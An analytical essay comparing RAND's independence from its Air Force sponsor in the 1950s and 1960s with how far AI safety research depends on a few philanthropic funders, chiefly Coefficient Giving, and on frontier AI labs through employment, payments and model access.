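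After a second large study, on air defence, also failed, RAND gave up its search for a general theory of air war and turned to narrower problems. Flawed assumptions are enough to explain the change, but the sponsor's displeasure may have hastened it, since Hounshell says the negative response to both studies let RAND's economists move to more manageable questions.

### Wohlstetter's bases

One of these narrower problems led to RAND's most famous study. In 1951 the Air Force asked for help choosing sites for new overseas bases. Its early jet bombers couldn't reach many Soviet targets from the United States, so Strategic Air Command, which operated them, placed many of them abroad. Prasad and Schneider say it had 32 bases across Europe and Asia. Because Air Force planners assumed they would have enough warning of a Soviet attack to launch their own bombers first, they expected RAND to tell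 them which sites would let the force strike most effectively.

Albert Wohlstetter, a logician who led a RAND team, asked how many American bombers would survive if the Soviet Union struck first. Bases within range of the Soviet Union were also within range of Soviet aircraft, which could arrive with little or no warning, and bombers flying low could avoid radar. A surprise attack might therefore destroy the American force on the ground. A force that can deter only by attacking first gives each side a reason to attack before the other. Wohlstetter's team argued that the bomber force should be able to survive an attack and then retaliate.

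This would have required Strategic Air Command to abandon many of its overseas bases or strengthen them to withstand a nuclear attack, according to RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a collection of anniversary essays by its staff. Many of the bombers would have moved back to the United States. General Curtis LeMay, who led the command, resisted. According to Prasad and Schneider, he feared he would have to give up some authority to the rest of the Air Force if the force were based at home, and he proposed several alternatives that left him in control. Wohlstetter then went over LeMay's head to the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, and to Twining.

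Accounts differ on how the Air Force first responded to the recommendations. Prasad and Schneider write that Wilson and Twining accepted them in full. James Digby, who worked at RAND for forty years, says in the anniversary collection that the Air Force resisted them at the time and followed them later, when it moved its Atlas missiles from above-ground launchers into protected silos. Both accounts may be partly right, since the advice on where to base the bombers was separate from the principle of protecting them.

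The study is stronger evidence of independence than Paxson's, because it threatened a powerful commander's control over his force and RAND's analysts kept pressing after he objected. But the Air Force had competing interests within it. If LeMay's fears were correct, the rest of the service would gain what he lost. A sponsor's headquarters may welcome a report that embarrasses one of its commands, and Twining's role is consistent with that.

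The recommendations also gave the Air Force reasons to spend. Closing bases abroad would have saved money, but bombers that started from the United States needed longer range or tanker aircraft to refuel them, and hardened structures cost more than ordinary ones. The argument from vulnerability was also useful in budget debates, whether or not Wohlstetter intended it to be. Some people held that a fairly small number of hydrogen bombs would deter the Soviet Union, but a small force looked less safe if a surprise attack could destroy most of it. In its preface to Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Air Force magazine used the article against this theory of "minimum deterrence", which it called a facile way of holding down defence spending. The magazine also warned against moving funds from the strategic striking force to "far less vital military missions".

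So the basing study hurt Strategic Air Command's interest in keeping control of its bombers but helped the Air Force's interest in a large budget. Its conclusions therefore have to be judged separately. The finding that the overseas bases were vulnerable deserves more confidence, because the command that had chosen those bases had strong reason to deny it. The implication that deterrence required a large, expensive force deserves less, because the Air Force would have welcomed it from any source.

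### Findings that helped a rival, and findings that arrived late

The basing study didn't threaten the Air Force's position relative to the other services, but two later studies may have. Prasad and Schneider report that the Air Force commissioned a RAND study to show that Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile, was inferior to bombers for delivering nuclear weapons, and that RAND found it superior. If their account is accurate, this is the clearest case in the record of a RAND finding against the Air Force's interest, because the Navy was competing with the Air Force for the nuclear mission and its funding. However, Prasad and Schneider don't name or quote the report, so it is weaker evidence than the basing study. In 1959, another RAND study questioned the effectiveness of the B-70, a bomber the Air Force wanted to build.

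The Air Force froze RAND's budget in the same year. Prasad and Schneider presume that the disputes were partly responsible. The Air Force's own budget had been shrinking since 1955, which would also explain the freeze.

RAND's anniversary essays contain a better-documented case of pressure. In the late 1950s a team began to study limited nuclear war, in which the two sides would use some nuclear weapons without attacking each other's homelands in full. They built a scenario set in Iran. Air Force planning at the time dealt only with all-out intercontinental war, and the Air Staff delayed releasing the results. The reports eventually circulated, but such a delay still matters because decisions about weapons and plans go ahead in the meantime without the unwelcome analysis.

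RAND's managers also restrained its analysts. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst, writes in the same collection that people with radical ideas had to get past sceptical colleagues and "a nervous management" before they could argue with the Air Force. He calls the managers' concern about challenging clients partly justified. RAND published the collection to celebrate its partnership with the Air Force, so his admission is more believable than the praise around it. Hounshell found a possible example in a 1958 paper by Herman Kahn, RAND's best-known writer on nuclear war, that argued for building shelters. In the preface, Kahn implied that one of RAND's research managers was unhappy that the paper was going outside the Air Force.

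Outsiders could check only part of what RAND wrote. In the mid-1950s it issued about 100 unclassified papers a year, most of which appeared in print, and it had placed reports in 40 libraries across the country with the Air Force's encouragement. But many of its studies for the Air Force were secret, so members of Congress or academic critics who doubted their assumptions could not redo the calculations. The published work was a poor sample for judging the Air Force's influence because it was largely mathematics, economics and Soviet studies, where the Air Force had less at stake than in the choice of a bomber.

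### The contract dispute of 1962

In the early 1960s Congress pressed the Air Force to spend less on defence consultants. Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, responded by trying to rein RAND in. Collbohm refused and told Zuckert's side that if the Air Force would not give RAND what it wanted, the only alternative was to close RAND's operations at once.

Max Golden, Zuckert's deputy, listened to Collbohm for more than an hour and reported to Zuckert in April 1962. Golden wrote sarcastically that the dedication of Collbohm and his colleagues had overwhelmed him. He added that the Air Force could not allow itself the "callous luxury" of endangering the national interest, as RAND could. He had agreed, "with a gun at our head", to keep the old terms.

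By 1962 the Air Force relied so heavily on RAND's analysis that Collbohm's threat to shut RAND down worked. That is hard to explain if RAND was helpless and its funder all-powerful. But Collbohm did not threaten to take RAND's researchers to another sponsor, which suggests that he had no other sponsor able to support the whole organisation. Each side could do the other great harm, and the Air Force was the more frightened side in this dispute.

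The episode is weaker evidence about RAND's conclusions, because the quarrel was over contract terms, and an organisation can bargain hard over money and freedom while agreeing with its client about everything else. Golden was also a negotiator explaining to his superior why he gave in, so he had a reason to describe the pressure on him as irresistible. His memo does establish that RAND's leaders were willing to risk the organisation's existence to keep their arrangements. That makes it less likely that fear of the Air Force routinely decided what they allowed their researchers to write.

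### What RAND left unquestioned

RAND contradicted its sponsor on bombers, bases and probably Polaris. These disagreements were about means, and the terms of RAND's work encouraged it to limit itself to those. The regulation asked RAND to recommend "preferred" methods of air warfare. In its briefing of about 1955, RAND explained that it and the Air Force used this word in the economist's sense, to mean whatever gives the greatest capability for a given amount of resources. An analyst whose purpose is to help the Air Force get the most out of its budget can say that it is spending its money badly, but has no reason to say that the money should go to the Army or back to the taxpayer.

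In the same briefing, the speaker suggested that a full-scale nuclear war might have become less likely as both sides built up large stocks of weapons. He warned that the Soviet Union might use the threat of all-out war as cover for limited attacks, and said that RAND had begun to study how the Air Force could be more useful in limited wars and in foreign policy. He did not ask whether the country could manage with a smaller Air Force. His assessment may have been sound, but the audience included RAND's client, and speakers rarely propose cuts to a client in that setting.

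Hounshell argues that the Cold War shaped RAND's research. Because the staff saw the Soviet Union as an enemy that could easily destroy the United States, they continually made assumptions that "structured the problems they chose" and influenced their methods and conclusions. His best example is *The Operational Code of the Politburo* (1951) by Nathan Leites, a Russian-born political scientist at RAND and a fervent anti-Bolshevik. Leites studied the writings of Lenin and Stalin and deduced the rules by which Soviet leaders acted. One rule was that the Party must seize any no man's land, since otherwise the enemy would. Another was that it must always try to gain control of a country, however backward.

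A method that infers a government's intentions from its founding texts is unlikely to show that the government has become more cautious. Yet Leites's book had great authority at RAND. Every member of the 1950s research staff whom Hounshell met in four years of research praised it as an inspiration. If Leites was wrong about Soviet intentions, every study that relied on him would have shared his error.

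Some of RAND's work could have shown that the threat was smaller than people feared. From 1948 its economists tried to establish reliable figures for Soviet prices, wages, investment and growth. A former research director told Hounshell that this work served as a check on the CIA's estimates. Unlike rules deduced from Lenin, measurements of coal and steel output can come out lower than expected. But steel output does not show whether a country's leaders intend to start a war. That question mattered most for the size of the American force, and the record of these years contains no RAND study of it that concluded the enemy was less dangerous than the Air Force supposed. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* also argued against finite deterrence, the strategy that would have needed the fewest weapons.

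The Air Force's money did not necessarily produce these assumptions. Prasad and Schneider quote the historian Alex Abella's remark that RAND did not test recruits for ideological correctness because it had no need to. The people who joined knew what they were joining. The diplomat George Kennan had published a similar account of Soviet conduct in 1947 without any help from RAND, and Hounshell thinks Leites's rules must have seemed familiar to Kennan's readers. American Heritage attributes RAND's nuclear doctrine largely to the isolation of its staff, who talked mostly to one another and came to believe that theirs was the only legitimate way to think about the bomb. Selection, shared background and isolation could together have produced everything Hounshell describes without any pressure from the Air Force.

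The Air Force's money still mattered, because it determined which shared assumptions a staff of a thousand worked from. It also influenced which questions RAND studied first. In about 1955, RAND said it had begun with strategic bombing partly because many of its first staff came from the aircraft industry and partly because long-range bombing was then the Air Force's most important problem. An equally talented group that feared the Soviet Union as much but had a different sponsor might have begun with armies in Europe, submarines or negotiations.

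Questions outside these limits could bring RAND trouble from people other than its sponsor. In 1958 the RAND study *Strategic Surrender* examined the conditions under which countries had surrendered. Senators accused RAND of planning for an American surrender, and the Senate voted 88 to 2 to forbid federal spending on studies of the subject. According to Prasad and Schneider, RAND's managers concluded that from then on they had to consider how politicians might misread their work. This pressure on research came from the public's elected representatives, who are usually the victims in the theory of capture.

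RAND's defenders say the Air Force was paying for independence from the start. Brent Bradley, who directed RAND's work for the service in the 1990s, writes in the anniversary collection that the founders wanted RAND to choose its own subjects as far as possible and to stay out of service doctrine and advocacy. He thinks the partnership survived its disputes because the Air Force had learned from experience to value unexpected views. RAND sometimes turned down Air Force work. When officials and senior officers asked Collbohm whether RAND might manage the engineering of the intercontinental missile, he refused because he thought it would change RAND unacceptably. Bruno Augenstein, who worked on RAND's missile studies, recalls that some of his colleagues thought Collbohm had overstated the danger.

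Air Force pilots rejected Paxson's bombers, LeMay fought the basing study, and the Air Staff held back the work on limited war. These reactions count against a more suspicious version of the defenders' argument, in which the Air Force tolerated some dissent because it made the rest of RAND's work more believable to Congress. Collbohm's remark about being thought objective suggests such a motive, but the Air Force did not behave like a sponsor staging harmless disagreements.

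The Air Force's tolerance of RAND's criticism also had a limit. For most of the 1950s RAND directed that criticism mainly to the Air Force, which could use it, delay it or ignore it. After 1961, when several RAND researchers joined Robert McNamara's Pentagon, the Secretary of Defense's office increasingly supported RAND studies that were often at odds with the Air Force. Hounshell concludes that this alienated the Air Force, which had created RAND and was its main patron. The Air Force began to build its own systems analysis staffs, largely independent of RAND, and in 1966 RAND decided to look for other work.

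## How far AI safety research depends on a few philanthropists

RAND was a single organisation, so its accounts showed how much it relied on the Air Force. AI safety researchers work in dozens of organisations with separate accounts, so a donor's share of the field's funding doesn't show how much each organisation relies on that donor. Some organisations may take nothing from a donor that supplies most of the field's money, and an organisation could rely on a single donor even if the field has many.

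### Who gives the money

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who want to apply for grants, donate or work in grantmaking, lists the main philanthropic funders. Its compiler describes many of the figures as best guesses from public information. The table below shows amounts in millions of dollars, with shares and squares calculated from the 2025 column.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Share squared | Forecast for 2026 |
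|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 0.521 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 0.012 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 6% | 0.004 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 0.003 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | under 0.001 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 2% | under 0.001 | no figure |
| Manifund | 6 | 1% | under 0.001 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 1% | under 0.001 | no figure |
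| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 554 | 100% | 0.54 | 1,780 |

Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, so its row combines several people's money. SFF distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Coefficient's $400 million covers only the grants it has published, from two of its funds. A separate count of SFF's 89 grants for 2025 put the total at about $34 million, of which about $29 million went to AI. Longview's figure also varies. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a fundraising appeal, gives Longview's 2025 total as over $50 million, including work on nuclear weapons. Some money is counted twice because a few of these funders give to each other. None of these corrections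 would change the order of the first two rows or bring any other funder close to Coefficient.

Coefficient Giving's lead comes partly from recent growth. Its grants for technical AI safety, meaning research on the models themselves, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Economists measure how far a few firms dominate a market with a concentration index, and the same index works for funders. It squares each funder's share of the total and adds the squares:

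H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

H is 1 if one funder supplies all the money, and 0.125, or 8 × (1/8)², if eight funders give equal amounts. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. For 2025 the eight active funders in the table give an H of 0.54, and Coefficient alone accounts for 0.52 of that. Dividing 1 by H gives about 1.9, so by this measure the field is about as concentrated as one with two equal-sized funders.

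Grantmaking staff are nearly as concentrated as the money. According to the bulletin, Coefficient has the equivalent of about 70 full-time people on AI safety, counting a share of its support staff, and the other ten funders have about 39 between them. A young organisation is therefore most likely to find someone at Coefficient with the time to examine an unusual proposal.

The forecasts for 2026 would lower Coefficient's share to 56 percent and the index to 0.38, but the forecast of $1 billion for Coefficient looks too high. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Berger expects Coefficient to give away $2 billion in 2026, with about $1 billion going to global health charities. AI safety could receive the other $1 billion only if Coefficient gave nothing to farm animals, pandemic preparedness or any of its other causes. Berger also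 warned in his March letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically this year. If it stayed at $400 million and all the other forecasts came true, Coefficient's share would fall to 34 percent and the index to 0.26.

That fall would depend mostly on two uncertain numbers, one for Longview and one for the OpenAI Foundation. The bulletin's compiler got Longview's $350 million by doubling its giving for the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation had made no AI safety grants by the end of 2025, and most of its wealth is a stake in one of the companies that safety researchers study.

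### Why published shares differ

Coefficient's share of AI safety funding is usually cited as either about 60 percent or 30 to 40 percent. The higher figure probably comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which draws on the funders' grant databases. It reports that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, gave $63.6 million of the $111.2 million granted in 2024, or 57 percent.

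The 2024 total of $111.2 million includes some money that isn't philanthropy: $10 million from the National Science Foundation, $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI and $3 million from a fund set up by the labs' industry body. Without these, the total is $88.3 million and Open Philanthropy's share is 72 percent, the same as Coefficient's in 2025. That share may be too low, because Open Philanthropy also gave money through other funders. It supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation planned to spend on AI safety over 2023 and 2024, and it gave $3.1 million to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023.

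The lower figure is harder to trace, but adding the labs' own spending gives a similar one. The overview estimated that spending for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, by multiplying the size of each safety team by average pay and doubling the result to cover overheads. This gave $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The overview described the estimate as probably conservative, since companies spend more on computing than non-profits do. Adding $32 million to the 2024 total reduces Open Philanthropy's share to 44 percent, and the range gives a share of 38 to 49 percent.

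The labs are much larger now, but recent estimates of their safety spending are poor. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* puts the labs' spending at $400 million to $700 million in 2025, with governments spending another $100 million to $200 million. The same table puts all philanthropic funding at $150 million to $250 million, which is less than Coefficient's published grants alone. The table also counts training models on human ratings as safety work, though that training also makes the products more useful. The lab figures therefore show only that estimates depend heavily on what people count as safety work.

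| What the total includes | Total ($ million) | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, philanthropy only | 88 | 72% |
| 2024, with government and company grants | 111 | 57% |
| 2024, with the labs' own teams as well | 143 | 44% |
| 2025, philanthropy only | 554 | 72% |
| 2025, with rough figures for labs and governments | 1,054 to 1,454 | 28 to 38% |

Coefficient Giving estimated in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, or four to seven times the total in the overview. Coefficient must have counted many more kinds of work. It presumably also counted more of its own grants, because it describes its share as "concentrated" in the same appeal.

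Government money is the least certain part of the total. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which later became the AI Security Institute. This was nearly three times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year, but it is unclear how many years the £100 million was meant to cover. Public funding for AI in general is larger. A British programme announced in 2022 put £117 million into doctoral training in AI, but trustworthy AI was only one of several themes, and it is not known how much of the money counts as funding for safety research.

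Which share matters depends on the complaint. OpenAI's payroll doesn't fund researchers who want to work outside the companies, so for independent non-profits the relevant figure is 72 percent. A critic who claims that the whole field thinks alike because one couple pays for it has to count the people the labs employ too, which probably brings Coefficient's share below half. But the labs also have an interest in the results, so counting their employees doesn't make the field independent.

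### Dependent organisations in a concentrated field

The Air Force provided 68 percent of RAND's outside funding in 1959. Because that figure describes one organisation's income, the fair comparison is with the share of funding that individual grantees get from Coefficient, not with Coefficient's 72 percent. Most of the money Coefficient gives away comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In late 2024 a grant recommender for SFF wrote that organisations eligible for Good Ventures money often got 80 percent of their funding from it. Such a grantee is about as dependent as RAND was in the early 1960s, when the Air Force provided more than 80 percent of its earnings.

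FAR.AI, a non-profit that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, may be more dependent than that. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces funding commitments for 2025 from a "diverse group" of organisations and names five principal supporters. A copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* lists a three-year grant of $28,675,000 from Coefficient in September 2025. If FAR.AI's announced total includes the whole grant and is only a little over $30 million, about 95 percent of the money came from Coefficient, and FAR.AI's own concentration index is about 0.91. One of the other four supporters is Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely in 2023, so some of the remaining money may also have come from Coefficient indirectly.

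Getting a high share of funding from one source is most dangerous when nobody else could take over. One test is whether another funder could become an organisation's majority funder if the main one left. FAR.AI's commitments come to about $10 million a year if they all run for three years, so a new majority funder would have to provide about $5 million a year. That is 8 percent of what Longview directed in 2025 and about 15 percent of what SFF gave. Either could do it by giving less to other applicants, but it would be a large commitment for both. SFF's average grant in 2025 was under $400,000. Longview's Frontier AI Fund, which makes grants at Longview's own discretion, paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months.

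Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they try to evade control. Coefficient awarded it $36.6 million in November 2025, and TNW described it in a headline as running on that grant. Redwood's exact dependence is uncertain because the grant doesn't reveal its total budget. But the grant is larger than SFF's combined giving that year, so few funders could replace it if Redwood lost it.

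The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, depended much less on Open Philanthropy. In 2022 it got about 40 percent of its money from Open Philanthropy and about 50 percent from direct donations. In 2023 Open Philanthropy's $3.1 million equalled 46 percent of what the fund granted. If Open Philanthropy had left, perhaps no single donor would have become the majority funder, so strictly the fund might have failed the replacement test. But it would have kept about half its income, so the test can exaggerate the danger to an organisation with many small donors.

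According to the same SFF recommender, two well-known groups, the evaluator METR and the Center for AI Safety, which advises xAI, had received no recent money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) as of late 2024. SFF gave the center $1.1 million and its political arm another $1.6 million. A critic can't attribute the two groups' conclusions to Coefficient merely because it dominates the field's funding.

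The field as a whole fails the replacement test on the 2025 figures. If Coefficient stopped giving, someone would have to provide more than $200 million a year to become the majority funder of the work Coefficient supports. All the other funders in the bulletin gave $154 million combined, so they couldn't have filled half the gap even if they had abandoned all their own grantees. If the 2026 forecasts are right, Longview alone could replace more than half of Coefficient's 2025 giving, but only by dropping nearly everything else its donors support.

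Coefficient itself gets most of its money from one couple. It directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, of which over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, so Moskovitz and Tuna supplied roughly four fifths. No other donor it advises is likely to replace them. Open Philanthropy once told applicants for AI governance grants that each of the other philanthropists it worked with gave far less to the issue than Open Philanthropy did. The couple also depend on Coefficient for advice, since Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that Good Ventures has no staff.

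RAND had bargaining power that these grantees lack. Franklin Collbohm could threaten to close RAND in 1962 because the Air Force had come to rely on its analysis. Coefficient spread its published AI safety money over 226 grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million each. If one grantee closed in protest, Coefficient would lose some good work but still have more than two hundred other grants. The donors are more exposed to outside criticism than the Air Force was, and a respected researcher's public resignation could embarrass them, but no single grantee has the leverage over Coefficient that RAND had over the Air Force.

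### What a dominant funder can change without giving orders

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, including research on whether digital minds could have feelings, outreach to high-school students, and the work of many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation. It also stopped supporting the rationality community, a network of people interested in improving their own reasoning, many of whom worried about AI long before most philanthropists did. The community includes Lightcone, which runs its forum LessWrong, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

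The SFF recommender guessed that the affected groups could apply for only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money after that. He estimated that their projects had to promise 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar to win a grant in SFF's next round. SFF had planned to give between $5 million and $15 million in the round and gave over $19 million, but Lightcone still faced a major shortfall, and Non-trivial, a programme for high-school students, was short by $1 million. These are one man's estimates, and he was writing to persuade other donors to step in. SFF's overspending is better evidence that good projects had lost support, because the fund acted on that view with its own money.

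This is influence by selection, because the groups kept their opinions but had less money to hire people who would publish them. Other donors can partly undo it. In 2026 Oliver Habryka of Lightcone announced Lightcone Commons, a fund whose first donors include Tallinn and Moskovitz.

Coefficient Giving acknowledged one of the gaps in its 2025 appeal, which said that Good Ventures may be the wrong donor for some conservative groups whose work on AI policy could be valuable. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, lists keeping AI safety bipartisan among Coefficient's principles, but staff may be unable to pay for conservative researchers from their largest source of money, even if they want them in the field.

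The way Coefficient finds grantees adds to its influence over the field. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, it usually identifies them through its own research rather than from applications, although it also runs open calls. An organisation outside its staff's networks might therefore never be considered.

Grantees may also adjust their plans in advance to suit a funder. An adviser to large donors has recalled strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He works across several causes and didn't say that these were AI safety groups. He also runs an advisory firm and a fund that could gain if donors spread their money more widely, and he told readers to discount his argument accordingly. The anecdote is plausible, since any organisation with one large customer would ask the same question. But it doesn't show how often the answer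 changed a research conclusion, because the idea could have been a new office or a training course.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development complain that the field's main funder has left them out. Berger and Oehlsen's list of the policy work they value includes safety standards, research on international institutions and laws requiring large developers to adopt safety practices, but not a pause. They also write that democracies should keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries, which would be a reason to be wary of a pause. This doesn't show that Coefficient turned such campaigners down, or that many applied. Tallinn is more sympathetic, and his stated priorities include speed limits for AI, veto committees and off-switches. But SFF, which he finances, gave less than a tenth as much as Coefficient in 2025, so a pause campaign that depended on him would have far less money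 to draw on.

### The funder's defence

Berger and Oehlsen say disagreement among grantees is intended. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when it didn't know which policies would help. Its head of AI governance, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote in 2020 that tighter regulation might reduce catastrophic risks or increase them by favouring countries with lower safety standards. The organisation therefore let grantees pursue different approaches, and many of them disagreed about how AI was dangerous and what to do about it.

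As an example, Berger and Oehlsen cite two papers, both from groups that Open Philanthropy had funded, on whether language models make biological attacks easier. One found that the models could help people with little or no laboratory training to develop new pathogens. The other, from RAND, a current Coefficient grantee, found that current models did not substantially increase the risk. Berger and Oehlsen note that the papers examined somewhat different conditions. RAND's result was the less alarming of the two, even though the funder worries about catastrophe. This counts against the idea that the funder requires grantees to reach a particular conclusion, although it chose this pair to illustrate its own openness.

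Open Philanthropy also held a contest for essays that would influence its views on AI risk. The top prize went to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, for a paper that strongly challenged Open Philanthropy's thinking. Few sponsors pay people to argue against them, and as far as the record shows, the Air Force never ran such a contest at RAND. But a prize costs little beside a budget of hundreds of millions, and rewarding a finished essay doesn't give a sceptic the salary, colleagues and job security to work on an objection for ten years. Steady funding for researchers who think the danger is small would be much stronger evidence of openness.

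In his 2025 letter, Berger warned his staff about a related danger, what he called the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. He wants Coefficient to take more responsibility for whole problems as it grows, and he admits that this will be in tension with the humility of a funder who just backs the best proposals that come in.

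Coefficient's appeal for more funders is an admission that goes further against its own interests, because it invites others to reduce its influence. Coefficient concedes that it has blind spots. For example, it was slow to recognise that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive, and in the meantime the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller and independent fund, was supporting some of that research. Coefficient also claims that it can usually point outside donors to grants that do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' next AI safety grant. The claim helps it recruit donors, which is a reason for some caution, but it also implies that Good Ventures has been leaving some of the best opportunities unfunded.

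According to Coefficient Giving, many of the leading grantees try to limit their dependence by taking only a minority of their money from any single source. Suppose a group sets the limit at half and has raised $2 million elsewhere. It can accept up to $2 million from Good Ventures, and every further dollar it raises from someone else lets it accept another, which gives outside donors unusual leverage. A group that can't find other donors has to stay small or give up the limit, and the SFF recommender's figure of 80 percent suggests that many gave it up. SFF has tried to help by offering some of its 2025 money as pledges to match outside donations. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* presents these pledges partly as a way to make grantees more independent.

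New donors don't necessarily change who assesses the grants. Coefficient advises more than 20 people who give significant amounts to AI safety, and it draws up lists of recommended grants to suit them. If a policy group's European donors follow those recommendations, the group still has to persuade Coefficient's staff that its work is worth funding. It may well look more independent in Brussels than a group funded by Moskovitz and Tuna, though, and its budget would be safer if the couple changed their minds.

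## Money, access and jobs that tie safety researchers to AI companies

A philanthropist who dislikes a finding can stop funding similar work, but a frontier lab may be able to keep the finding from being published, because it employs the researcher or controls the model. The labs have four kinds of ties to safety researchers, which give them very different amounts of control.

### Four ties, ranked by control

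Employment is the closest tie. The lab pays employees a salary, owns their work and usually grants them equity (shares or a claim on shares). Outside researchers are tied by access if they need something only the lab has, such as an unreleased model or the lab's internal records. They are tied by payment if the lab buys their research or gives them free computing. The tie is most distant when a researcher takes money from a donor who owns part of a lab.

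| Tie | What the lab can do about an unwelcome finding | Who else could supply the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| Employment and equity | Block the paper or dismiss the author | Another employer, often at lower pay |
| Access to models and data | Restrict what outsiders see, or refuse the next request | Nobody, if the model is unreleased |
| Payment or free computing | End the contract or the free use | Donors, governments and other clients |
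| Funder's stake in the lab | Nothing directly | Other donors |

Access ranks above payment because a group that loses a lab's money can look for another donor, but only the lab can let it examine an unreleased model. A funder's financial stake in the lab ranks last, even though it can be very large, because the lab can't use it to punish anyone. The stake gives the funder a reason to want the lab to prosper, but it affects research only if the funder acts on it or the researcher expects the funder to.

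### Employment and equity

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and the agreement forbade signers to mention that it existed. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. The company then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

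Beth Barnes, who heads METR, which she founded and which evaluates OpenAI's models, had signed a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. She wrote that she had thought it absurd that OpenAI could sue her for saying something true and reasonable, and that lawyers later told her the agreement was probably unenforceable. She had also sold all her OpenAI equity to limit real or apparent conflicts with METR's work. Her case shows that ties to an employer can continue after the job ends, but it doesn't show that METR softened any finding.

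Labs can also control what their current employees publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. One employee said the company had blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look worse than OpenAI's GPT-4, and had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like an attack on a rival. The second case suggests that DeepMind's managers wanted to avoid trouble, not only to protect Gemini's reputation. Outsiders would not have known that either paper existed.

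Economists at OpenAI had a similar complaint. In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two members of the company's economic research team had left, and that people close to the team thought OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and serving as the company's advocacy arm. OpenAI disputed this account and said it had broadened the team's work. METR now lists Cunningham among its technical staff. His complaint is evidence of a dispute over what to publish, but it doesn't show that anything the team published was wrong.

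A lab can influence people it doesn't employ if they hope to work there. Barnes has said that METR's fundraising limits its recruiting, especially because pay at AI companies has risen steeply. Researchers also move from AI companies to METR. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) reports that METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bak-Coleman objects that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Pending offers probably matter most, because the lab can still withdraw them.

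### Payment, free computing and access

The best-known dispute over a lab's payments concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute, released it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record on the test. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding some problems back as a check.

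Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that Epoch's contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but for six weeks readers didn't know the test had a sponsor and so couldn't take that into account when judging it.

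Epoch AI now names its clients in *Support us*, which lists a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024, model evaluations for xAI in 2025, and work for METR on a software engineering test. This disclosure lets readers decide how much to discount the work, though it doesn't end the financial tie.

METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text by which labs measure and charge for use of their models. METR has become stricter about donations from lab employees. Barnes once said that it was open to them if they made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. METR's *Why donate?* now states that it cannot accept donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction.

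The free tokens matter less as income than as a sign that METR needs access. For years METR had no guarantee of that access. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR’s auditing role*, METR described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements or access commitments. In October 2026 a METR team began receiving employee-like access at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

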